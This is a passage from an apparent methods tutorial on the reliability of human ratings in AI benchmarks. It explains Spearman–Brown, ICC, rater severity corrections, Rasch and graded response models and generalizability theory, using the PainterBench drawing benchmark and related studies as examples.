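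The formula also means that researchers can make almost any ratings look reliable by averaging enough of them. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026) reports the ICC for ratings of chatbots' medical answers, both for a single rater and for the average of three. Averaging raised the ICC from 0.15 to 0.35 for relevance and from 0.52 to 0.77 for quality. In both cases, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the higher figure from the lower one, so the higher figure is not additional evidence that the raters agreed.

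It follows that we can't compare the reliability of two studies' averages without adjusting for the number of raters. Patterson and colleagues had three further sets of drawings rated, besides the main AuDrA set. Running Spearman–Brown backwards gives the approximate consistency of one rater in each:

| Drawings | Raters | Reliability of the average | Implied for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuDrA, 670 from incomplete shapes | 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
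| AuDrA, 722 from incomplete shapes | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| AuDrA, 679 from outlines of objects | 3 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| PainterBench | 12 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

PainterBench's average is more reliable than two of the three AuDrA averages, although its individual raters were the least consistent of all.

Reliability estimates also depend on which version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) is used. For the main AuDrA set, Patterson and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.90, using the ICC for consistency. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used the one-way ICC on the same ratings and got 0.39 for a single rater and 0.84 for an average of eight. At least part of the gap probably comes from differences in how harshly raters score, which count as error in the one-way ICC but not in the consistency ICC.

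### How PainterBench arrived at twelve raters

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted their averages to be about as reliable as AuDrA's and set 0.75 as the minimum, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Putting that into Spearman–Brown gives

$$\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1} \ge 0.75 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 0.25\,k\rho_1 \ge 0.75\,(1-\rho_1) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{3(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1}.$$

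They then had to estimate $\rho_1$ from ratings, so they ran a pilot study in which workers rated one batch of 30 drawings. The one-way ICC for creativity was 0.33. Taking that estimate at face value, they would need 3 × 0.67/0.33 = 6.1 raters, rounded up to seven.

But 30 drawings are a small sample, so the researchers used a *bootstrap* to see how far off the estimate might be. They drew many new samples of 30 from the same drawings, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ICC for each. This gave a lower confidence bound of 0.21, which they used for planning instead. The rule then gives 3 × 0.79/0.21 = 11.3, which rounds up to twelve raters. Recognizability needed only eight, but they collected twelve ratings for both questions.

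The caution paid off. In the full study, alpha for creativity was 0.25, compared with 0.31 in the pilot. (The pilot's alpha was close to its one-way ICC of 0.33, as expected.) Using 0.25 as the reliability of one rating, Spearman–Brown gives

$$\rho_{12} = \frac{12 \times 0.25}{1 + 11 \times 0.25} = \frac{3}{3.75} = 0.80,$$

which is the composite reliability the researchers report. The two figures that looked so different at the start are therefore consistent with each other. The match is actually a little closer than it should be, since severity counts as error in alpha but not in the consistency ICC behind the 0.80. Either the workers differed little in severity, or the calculation did not fully separate severity from the rest.

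The pilot's 0.33 had predicted a reliability of 0.85, which was too optimistic. With only seven raters, the full study would have reached 0.70, below the target, and nine would have been just enough. The bootstrap could easily have been too optimistic as well, because it accounted for random variation in the choice of drawings but not of workers. For recognizability, the pilot's alpha of 0.41 nearly matched the full study's 0.40.

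More raters would have brought diminishing returns. At 0.25 for a single rater, the reliability of the average grows like this:

| Raters per drawing | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Getting from 0.80 to 0.90 would take more than twice as many ratings.

The remaining error weakens correlations but does not bias any model's average. The observed correlation between two measures is the true one multiplied by the square root of each measure's reliability. For example, the correlation of 0.40 between the error-free ink count and rated creativity would rise to about 0.40/√0.80 = 0.45 if the ratings were perfectly reliable.

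### The same raters, more similar drawings

Reliability depends on how much the responses differ as well as on the raters, because it is a share of the total variance. If we remove the worst and best drawings from the five-drawing table, the consistency of a single rater drops from 0.71 to 0.30, and that of the four-rater average from 0.91 to 0.63. The ratings themselves haven't changed, but the three remaining drawings differ less from one another, and they happen to include the ones D had unusual opinions about.

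*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) repeats the advice to calculate an ICC from a varied sample of at least 30 observations, with at least three raters. The advice is sensible, but an ICC from a varied sample will overstate how reliable the ratings are on a less varied one.

PainterBench's 0.80 comes from a very varied set of drawings, from GPT-6 Astra's snails to scattered circles and zigzags by the weakest models. Someone who wants to know which of GPT-5.6 Luna's drawings are the most creative would be comparing a less varied set. On the 0–1 scale, the composite scores of Luna's 150 drawings have a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.17 for all the drawings. (The paper does not report the 0.17 directly, but the models' lead over the human sample was 0.15, or 0.88 standard deviations.)

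With a reliability of 0.80, error makes up 20% of the overall variance, which is 0.20 × 0.17² = 0.0058. If we assume that the ratings of Luna's drawings contain as much error as those of other drawings, the reliability among Luna's drawings is

$$\frac{0.11^2 - 0.0058}{0.11^2} = \frac{0.0063}{0.0121} \approx 0.5.$$

So about half of the variation in Luna's scores would be rating error. That much error alone typically makes two composites differ by about 0.1, roughly the standard deviation of Luna's scores. It would be unwise to call one of Luna's drawings more creative than another because it scored 0.65 and the other 0.58.

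For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation leaves almost no variation between drawings beyond rating error. Its drawings' scores had a standard deviation of 0.34 on the five-point scale, about what error alone would produce, compared with 0.47 for Luna's. The assumption of equal error is more doubtful here, because Astra's drawings averaged nearly 4 and ratings near the top of the scale have less room to differ. Still, PainterBench's ratings are much better for distinguishing between models than between drawings by the same model.

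### More items or more raters per item

A researcher with a fixed budget can collect a few ratings of many responses or many ratings of a few. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

If the goal is to estimate a model's average rating, a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose the model responds once to each of $N$ items and each response gets $K$ ratings. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the model's average is

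$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}.$$

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, $NK$, and therefore the second term. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the best design uses as many items as possible, with one rating each.

PainterBench has 1,800 creativity ratings of Luna's drawings, twelve for each of 150 drawings. Given the variances above, the standard error of Luna's average is about 0.009. If Luna had drawn 1,800 different shapes and each drawing had received one rating, the standard error would have been about 0.0065. This modest improvement would have required 1,650 more drawings. The single ratings would also have been nearly useless for judging individual drawings, with a reliability of about 0.08.

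Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have found cases in which the opposite strategy is better. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) built a simulator from real collections of human ratings, such as 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity on a five-point scale. The simulator could generate any number of further items and ratings. They also simulated two AI models that rate the same items. Model A's ratings follow the same distribution as the human ones, while model B's deviate slightly from it. The researchers then examined how many items and ratings it takes to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that A is better.

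The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure used to score the models. With *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean, it could be worth spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings for each, or 25,000 in all, which is far more than most studies collect. When the measure was the share of items on which model A came closer to the human mean than model B, more items with fewer ratings per item worked better.

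The first result occurs because noise in the ratings pushes the human and model means apart. Suppose individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1. With five human ratings and five from the model, even a perfect model's mean will be about 0.50 away from the human mean on average. A model that rates everything 0.2 too high will be about 0.53 away, so the two models are hard to tell apart. With 100 ratings each, the distances are about 0.11 and 0.21. Adding items would not widen the gap between the models, because the same noise affects every item.

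PainterBench's score, however, is a plain average of ratings, so errors above and below the true value cancel out instead of adding up as they do in an average of absolute distances. Advice to collect 25 or 100 ratings per item therefore applies to a benchmark like this only if someone wants to predict the rating of each drawing.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", in *Forest vs Tree*. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 per item. Two of their measures show the contrast well. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. *Total variation* compares all the answers, so a model loses credit if 90% of its answers are "toxic" when only 60% of people's are. The table gives the smallest budget that detected a moderately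 worse model, with the best number of ratings per item at that budget:

| Data | Accuracy: budget | Ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
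| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases. For total variation, the best number was always at least 40. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well.

However, 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover one. Eight comments, or eight starting shapes, are too few for a benchmark to be trusted. The simulation works with so few because model B has the same proportion of noise mixed into its answers on every item, so almost any item will reveal the noise. Real models are better at some items than others. A model that is good at turning curves into animals but bad at using straight lines could look excellent or terrible depending on which eight shapes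 were chosen. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check their results against newly collected ratings.

Both sets of simulations also assume that ratings of different items are independent. In practice, the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers drew new samples from these ratings in two ways, either choosing raters separately for each conversation or using one group of raters for all of them.

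Keeping the raters together raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 for a measure similar to total variation. The true optimum may be higher, since 100 was the largest number tested. For accuracy, the best number stayed at 40. In the toxicity data, where a group of people rated each batch of 20 comments, taking the batches into account raised the best number from 9 to 20 and the budget needed from 500 to 1,000 ratings.

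Rating more items does not average out the habits of a fixed group of raters. If five people with unusual taste rate everything, their taste will affect the thousandth drawing's ratings as much as the first's. PainterBench is less exposed to this problem than a study with a few judges because each worker rated only 30 drawings, so adding drawings would also have meant adding workers.

### When few raters suffice

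The best evidence for using few raters comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents, by 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Three translators assessed each document. To test whether a repeated study would confirm the ranking, they simulated smaller studies using only some of these assessments and counted how often every significant difference between two systems in one study went in the same direction in another.

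For the same number of assessments, studies with one translator per document were consistently more stable than studies with two translators per document and half as many documents, even though the translators often disagreed. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the Chinese systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 (by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation was 0.85 when the researchers ranked the systems over all the documents that both translators had assessed, because much of the disagreement about individual documents averaged out.

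Having the same translator assess every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings, compared with assigning the translations at random. A strict translator then lowers all the systems' scores, not just one system's. A drawing benchmark could do the same by giving each worker the drawings that different models made from the same shape.

Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply to non-expert raters, and it concerns only the ranking of systems. Scoring individual outputs is more demanding. They mention an earlier study by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which found that scoring a single translation accurately took at least 15 ratings from crowd workers.

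Twelve ratings per drawing were more than enough for PainterBench's main ranking. GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite by 0.46. If other models' drawings vary about as much as Luna's, a single rating per drawing would have given that difference a standard error of only about 0.03. But Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.60 and 0.59, and telling them apart would take more drawings. Each model made only 150, so under the same assumption, the gap between them would be about as large as its standard error even with unlimited raters.

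## Strict raters, lenient raters and how scores are corrected

In the five-drawing table, rater C consistently gave higher scores than rater B. Psychologists call regular distortions like this *rater effects*, and averaging over more drawings does not remove them.

### Severity, centrality, drift and halo

Suppose six drawings deserve creativity ratings of 3, 5, 2, 3, 5 and 2, in the order in which people see them. (Nobody knows what a real drawing deserves, but pretending that we do makes the patterns easier to see.)

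| Rater | Ratings, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3, 5, 2, 3, 5, 2 | 3.3 |
| Severe | 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1 | 2.3 |
| Central | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 |
| Drifting | 3, 5, 2, 2, 4, 1 | 2.8 |

The severe rater takes a point off every drawing. *Centrality* is a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale. The central rater has the same average as the accurate one, but scores the best and worst drawings only one point apart instead of three. *Drift* is a change in a rater's standards over time. The last three drawings are as good as the first three, but the drifting rater gives each of them a point less.

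*Halo* occurs when one impression influences several ratings, so it can only appear if raters answer more than one question. If the same six drawings deserve 5, 2, 4, 5, 2 and 4 for recognizability, a rater who gives them 3, 5, 2, 3, 5 and 2 has probably just repeated their own creativity ratings.

Halo is hard to prove with real drawings. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that creativity and recognizability correlate at 0.61 across the models' drawings, and at 0.38 on average among drawings by the same model. Workers may have let one answer influence the other, but some drawings may really be both more creative and easier to recognize. One test would be to correlate the creativity ratings from half of the workers with the recognizability ratings from the other half. If the correlation dropped by more than the smaller number of ratings would explain, halo in individual workers would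 account for part of the original correlation.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that rater effects are a bigger danger in AI research than in educational testing. Testing companies have large pools of trained raters, many of them career raters, and some research has found few large effects among them. AI researchers often hire crowd workers or temporary specialists. If the pool is small, a few unusual raters can change the results.

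### How the choice of raters can create or hide a difference

On average, the four raters' scores in the five-drawing table differ from the overall mean by +0.2 (A), −0.8 (B), +1.0 (C) and −0.4 (D). Suppose two models draw equally well, but A and C rate the first model's drawings while B and D rate the second's. The first model's average will be 0.6 points too high and the second's 0.6 too low. That gap of 1.2 points is twice the lead that PainterBench's models had over the human sample. If all four raters rated both models, the differences in severity would cancel out.

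*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case in which rater severity hid a difference. A recruitment company uses an AI agent to interview job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and scored them on a checklist that included pauses, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. Two reviewers did nearly all the work. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

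Between the 9 May and 10 August batches, the average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. B scored none of the interviews in the May batch but 112 of the 260 (43%) in the August batch. B's strictness therefore lowered the August average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34, which hid most of the improvement, estimated by Zhang and Esposito at 0.48. Over the whole study they estimate a rise of 0.53, although the raw scores showed almost no trend.

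The correction relies on the batches that both reviewers worked on. Within a batch, A and B judged the same agent at the same time, so a steady gap between them must come from the reviewers, provided neither received more difficult interviews. Reviewer A's scores, which need no correction on their own, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 for the corrected scores. But the method can't rule out that both reviewers gradually became more lenient, and the mix of candidates also changed during the study.

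### Standardizing each rater's ratings

The simplest correction is to express each rating relative to the same person's other ratings. If rater $j$ gives response $n$ a rating of $y_{nj}$, the *standardized* rating is

$$z_{nj} = \frac{y_{nj}-\bar{y}_j}{s_j},$$

where $\bar{y}_j$ is the average of all that rater's ratings and $s_j$ is their standard deviation.

In the five-drawing table, A's ratings average 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.14, so A's 5 for the last drawing becomes (5 − 3.4)/1.14 = 1.40. B gave the same drawing a 4, which becomes (4 − 2.4)/1.14 = 1.40. B rated every drawing exactly one point below A, so their standardized ratings match on all five drawings. C's 5 for the last drawing becomes only 0.96, because C gives high ratings to almost everything. Subtracting the average corrects for severity, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for centrality.

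Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used this adjustment. They standardized each worker's ratings, averaged the results for each drawing and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

Standardizing assumes that a worker's habits stay the same, that the steps between ratings are equal and, most importantly, that everyone received equally good and equally varied drawings. Suppose one worker gets five excellent drawings and rates them 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, while another gets five poor ones and rates them 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. After standardizing, both sets become −1.10, −1.10, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.73, so the real difference of three points between them is lost.

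Each PainterBench worker rated a single batch of 30 drawings. The paper does not describe how the researchers put the batches together, which matters because each worker's standardized ratings always average zero. If each batch had contained only one model's drawings, every model would have received the same score, but the actual scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The batches must therefore have mixed the models, and the gap between the models and the human sample means that at least some batches also mixed human drawings with the models' drawings.

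The correction also made almost no difference to the ranking, because the differences between strict and lenient workers had largely cancelled out across so many workers and mixed batches. The models' raw averages ran from 2.12 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to 3.95 for GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through those two models' raw and corrected scores predicts the corrected scores of the other 12 models and the human sample to within 0.01.

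Batch makeup affects the scores of individual drawings more. If the batches were random and all twelve workers saw the same 30 drawings together, the average quality of a batch would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. A drawing in a strong batch would score about 0.03 too low. This is small compared with the rating error of about 0.08 in a single drawing's score.

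Dividing by the standard deviation can give the least attentive worker the most influence on a drawing's score. If a bored worker gives 29 drawings a 3 and one drawing a 4, the 4 becomes a standardized rating of more than 5. For a worker whose ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, a 5 becomes 1.7. PainterBench's screening would not have caught the bored worker, because their ratings were not all identical.

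### The many-facet Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre developed in 1989, estimates how strict each rater is instead of assuming that everyone saw equally good work. It describes the odds that a rater will choose rating $k$ rather than the next one down:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_{nij}=k)}{P(y_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - (\alpha_j + \delta_i + \tau_k).$$

For a drawing benchmark, the terms are:

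- $P(y_{nij}=k)$, the probability that rater $j$ gives rating $k$ to a drawing that model $n$ made from starting shape $i$
- $\theta_n$, the quality of model $n$'s drawings
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of earning a high rating with starting shape $i$
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of rater $j$
- $\tau_k$, the *threshold* for rating $k$, which is how hard it is to get from $k-1$ to $k$.

(A researcher who wants a separate $\theta$ for each drawing must leave out $\delta$, because each drawing comes from only one shape and the ratings cannot separate the two.)

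Take a model with a quality of 1, a shape of average difficulty (0) and a strict rater with a severity of 1. Let the thresholds for ratings 2 to 5 be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The log odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1 − (1 + 0 + 0.5) = −0.5, so a 4 is $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ times as likely as a 3. The other steps work in the same way. If we give rating 1 a weight of 1 and multiply by the odds at each step, the five weights are 1, 4.48, 7.39, 4.48 and 1. The probability of a 4 is its share of the total:

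$$P(4) = \frac{4.48}{1+4.48+7.39+4.48+1} = 0.24.$$

Changing only the rater gives quite different ratings for the same work:

| Rater's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |
| 0 (average) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| −1 (lenient) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 4.48 |

In practice we know the ratings but not the terms, so a computer searches for the term values that make the actual ratings most likely. The researcher can then report a *fair average*, the mean rating each model would get from an average rater with an average shape. In this example it is 3.87.

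The Rasch model also accounts for the limits of the scale. C rated the first four drawings two points higher than B did, but the last only one point higher, because B had given it a 4 and the scale stops at 5. Subtracting a constant would make C seem less generous towards the last drawing. In the Rasch model, the same difference in severity produces a smaller gap near the top of the scale.

The standard version assumes that all the ratings reflect a single quality, that each rater is equally strict about everything, and that all raters are equally good at telling strong work from weak. It also requires some of the raters or drawings in each batch to appear in other batches. Without that overlap, adding 1 to the quality of every drawing in a batch and 1 to the severity of everyone who rated it leaves $\theta - \alpha$ and every probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether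 a batch with low scores had poor drawings or strict raters.

PainterBench lacks that overlap if its batches were fixed. A researcher could still connect the batches by estimating one quality value for each model instead of one for each drawing, because each model had drawings in several batches. This works only if a model's drawings are about as good in one batch as in another.

### How much the Rasch correction changes

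The benefit depends heavily on who rated what, as Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, showed by deleting ratings from finished studies. In one study, 298 people had thought of ideas for six tasks, such as unusual uses for a can, and four raters had scored every idea. The researchers treated the corrected scores from the full data as the benchmark and checked how closely other scores matched them:

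| Ratings kept | Correlation without correction | Correlation with correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | (benchmark) |
| Half: two of the four raters per person | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| A quarter: two raters and half the tasks | 0.64 | 0.74 |

When every rater rated everything, the correction changed almost nothing, because a strict rater lowered all the scores alike. The correction mattered when different people had different raters. In that case, corrected scores from half of the ratings matched the full data almost perfectly.

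The correction helped less in the second study, in which three raters scored two metaphors by each of 132 people. With two-thirds of the ratings, it raised the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.93, and with 43% of them it made no difference (0.74 either way). With 43%, most people had just two ratings, both from the same rater, so random error probably outweighed any gain from correcting for severity.

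Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a much larger effect. They reanalysed an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, and the raters also scored human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article for comparison. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human summaries. One of the two had received many of its ratings from rater 10, who was unusually strict and tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

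The researchers conclude that the raw ranking was misleading, but the corrected one is also open to doubt. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered all 19 scores together. Primi and colleagues found that the correction hardly matters under similar conditions. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not get a joint analysis to work. Separate analyses do not automatically share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from the method. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

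### When severity is more than one number

The assumption that a rater is equally strict about everything is often wrong. In the study of the AI interviewer, reviewer B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on pauses but only 0.13 below on the structure of the conversation, and the two agreed about whether the video had frozen. They mostly differed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. But B was more lenient about critical failures, reporting them in 2.2 percentage points fewer interviews. The overall gap between the two ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches.

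Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found something similar with language models as raters. Nine models answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence, and the analysis allowed each model's severity to differ between questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity on that question differed significantly from its general severity. For PainterBench, this suggests estimating each worker's severity separately for creativity and recognizability.

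The Rasch model can also reveal problems with the rating scale. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, since a comment should have to be more violent to earn "strongly agree" than "agree". On the question about violence, the nine language models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order.

For example, suppose that on a three-point scale the threshold for a 2 is 1 and the threshold for a 3 is −1. If quality minus severity is 0, the probabilities of the three ratings are 42%, 16% and 42%. A 2 is not the most likely rating at any level of quality. Raters would mostly jump from 1 to 3, so the middle rating would not work as a separate step. They might still agree closely about which comments deserve a 1 and which a 3. Merging the 2 with one of its neighbours would usually solve the problem. This had already been done for human raters in the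 collection of comments, where the five possible answers to a question about genocide were reduced to two.

Neither a high alpha nor standardized ratings would show whether raters treat the five points on PainterBench's scale as five distinct levels. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender do not report testing this.

### Judge Response Theory

Raters also differ in how well they tell strong work from weak, which the standard Rasch model ignores. In 2019, the psychologists Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed *Judge Response Theory*, which treats each judge like an exam question. A strict judge is like a hard question, and a discerning judge is like a question that reliably separates good students from weak ones.

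The theory covers several statistical models. One of the most useful is the *graded response model*, which gives the probability that judge $j$ will give response $n$ a rating of $k$ *or higher*:

$$P(y_{nj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_n-b_{jk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is again the quality of the response. The threshold $b_{jk}$ is the quality at which judge $j$ has a 50% chance of giving at least a $k$, so a strict judge has high thresholds and a central judge has widely spaced ones. The *discrimination* $a_j$ is how sharply the judge separates responses on either side of a threshold. The probability of exactly 4 is the probability of 4 or higher minus the probability of 5.

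Suppose two judges both have a threshold of 1 for giving at least a 4, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other of 0.5:

| Quality of the drawing | Discerning judge gives at least 4 | Undiscerning judge gives at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A high rating from the first judge is much better evidence that the drawing is good, so the model gives that judge's ratings more weight. Standardizing instead gives extra weight to the single 4 from the bored worker whose other 29 ratings were threes.

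The graded response model has more to estimate, because each judge has four thresholds and a discrimination on a five-point scale. The 50 students who rated the AuDrA drawings gave enough ratings for this, but PainterBench has only 30 creativity ratings from each worker, and estimates based on so few would be poor. The model also assumes that all the judges respond to the same underlying quality and that their habits do not change. Unlike the many-facet Rasch model, it has no term for the difficulty of the task.

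*Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment* (Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek, 2025) compares several of these models, including the many-facet Rasch model, on an existing dataset. In that dataset, 201 people suggested unusual uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope, and three raters scored each of their 4,752 ideas. The graded response model fitted the ratings best, but the corrected scores still correlated highly with plain averages. The paper attributes this to the good agreement between the raters. The design must have helped too, since all three raters scored every idea and so each rater's severity affected everyone equally.

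### Whether a correction removes legitimate standards

A strict rater may have good reasons for giving low scores, although the word "severe" suggests a mistake. Perhaps B has seen hundreds of snails drawn from curved lines and no longer finds them creative, while C is seeing one for the first time. Adjusting both raters' scores to the standard of an average rater would remove the effect of B's experience.

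The correction does not have to treat B as wrong. Zhang and Esposito say their method cannot show which reviewer was right about the AI interviewer. It puts all the interviews on one reviewer's scale, and the improvement over time is the same size whichever reviewer's scale they choose. Correcting B's ratings likewise preserves B's ranking of the drawings. It removes only the part that applies equally to every drawing, which cannot help anyone choose between them. Without the correction, that part would lower the score of whichever model happened to get B as a rater.

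Standardizing scores removes information about how good the drawings are in absolute terms. If B thinks all five are mediocre, the standardized scores no longer show that opinion. Researchers can preserve some of this information by publishing the original averages next to the corrected ones, as PainterBench does.

The objection is stronger when raters differ about particular drawings. If B is strict only about snails, B's overall severity will not explain the low ratings for snails, and the Rasch model will treat them as random error, although they may contain real information. If B's ratings often differ from everyone else's, the graded response model will also estimate that B is undiscerning and give B less weight, even if B is the only rater who knows how common snails are.

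## The spread of scores across many different answers

Each model's scores still vary after correcting for strict raters, because every response to an open-ended item is new. A model's average describes only one feature of its score distribution. The table shows the spread of composite scores for six PainterBench models, with 150 drawings each, and for the human sample.

| | Mean, 0–1 scale | Mean, five-point scale | Standard deviation, five-point scale |
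|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 3.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 3.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.61 | 3.12 | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.52 | 2.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.37 | 2.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 2.12 | 0.44 |
| Human sample | 0.41 | 2.39 | 0.57 |

Across all 14 models, the standard deviations range from 0.34 to 0.57, so the distributions overlap a good deal. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a random drawing by Claude Fable 5 will outscore a random one by GPT-5.6 Luna about a third of the time, although Luna's average is clearly higher.

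A model's scores can vary widely because a few of its outputs failed. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that Fable 5 left five canvases blank or nearly blank, in one case after undoing everything it had drawn. If the raters gave those five canvases an average of 1.2, the five alone would account for about a quarter of the variance in Fable 5's scores.

### Where the variance comes from

We can write each rating as the overall mean plus five effects, each with its own variance:

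- *Model* ($\sigma^2_m$): some models draw better than others on average.
- *Item* ($\sigma^2_i$): some shapes lead to higher scores for every model.
- *Model-by-item* ($\sigma^2_{mi}$): a shape suits some models better than others.
- *Replicate* ($\sigma^2_r$): the same model does better on one attempt at a shape than on another.
- *Rating error* ($\sigma^2_e$): one rating of a drawing differs from another.

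If the effects are independent, the variance of a single rating is the sum of the five effects' variances. Averaging twelve ratings reduces the last of these, $\sigma^2_e$, to $\sigma^2_e/12$.

The published PainterBench figures allow a rough split of the variance in composite scores. On the five-point scale, the variance between the 14 model means is about 0.29, and the average variance among one model's drawings is about 0.20, so differences between models account for about 59% of the total. Rating error accounts for 20%, since the composites have a reliability of 0.80. Items, model-by-item effects and replicates together account for the remaining 21%. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report that the item variance is near zero, but their analysis does not separate model-by-item effects from replicates.

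Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated the effects of model, prompt and repeated attempts. They asked 12 language models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each prompt 100 times per model. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas. The model explained 41% of the variance in these scores, the prompt 36%, the combination of model and prompt 12%, and repeated attempts 11%.

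These shares do not carry over to drawings. The ten prompts were all about the same bottle, and some pushed hard for originality, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. PainterBench changes the shape but keeps the instruction the same, which helps explain why its items matter less. The 11% for repeated attempts is also low because each attempt produced an average of about 48 ideas, and the researchers averaged the scores within each list, which hides most of the variation between single ideas.

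### Generalizability theory

The standard method for estimating these parts is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It splits error by source, whereas older test theory has a single error term. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score would carry over to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, such as other shapes or other raters. Each kind of condition is called a *facet*.

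The first step, a *G-study*, estimates the variances. For PainterBench, it would start with the five drawings that one model made from one shape, whose scores differ only because of replicate variation and rating error. We would estimate the rating error from the disagreement between workers, then subtract it to get the replicate variance. Next, we would average the five drawings' scores and compare that average with what the overall levels of the model and the shape predict. Any variation beyond what replicates and rating error explain is the model-by-item variance. With only one drawing per shape, we could not tell whether a low score came from a shape that doesn't suit the model or from an unlucky attempt.

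The second step, a *D-study*, uses the variances to predict how precise another design would be. With $n_i$ items, $n_r$ replicates of each and $n_j$ ratings per response, the standard error of a model's mean is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_i n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r n_j}}.$$

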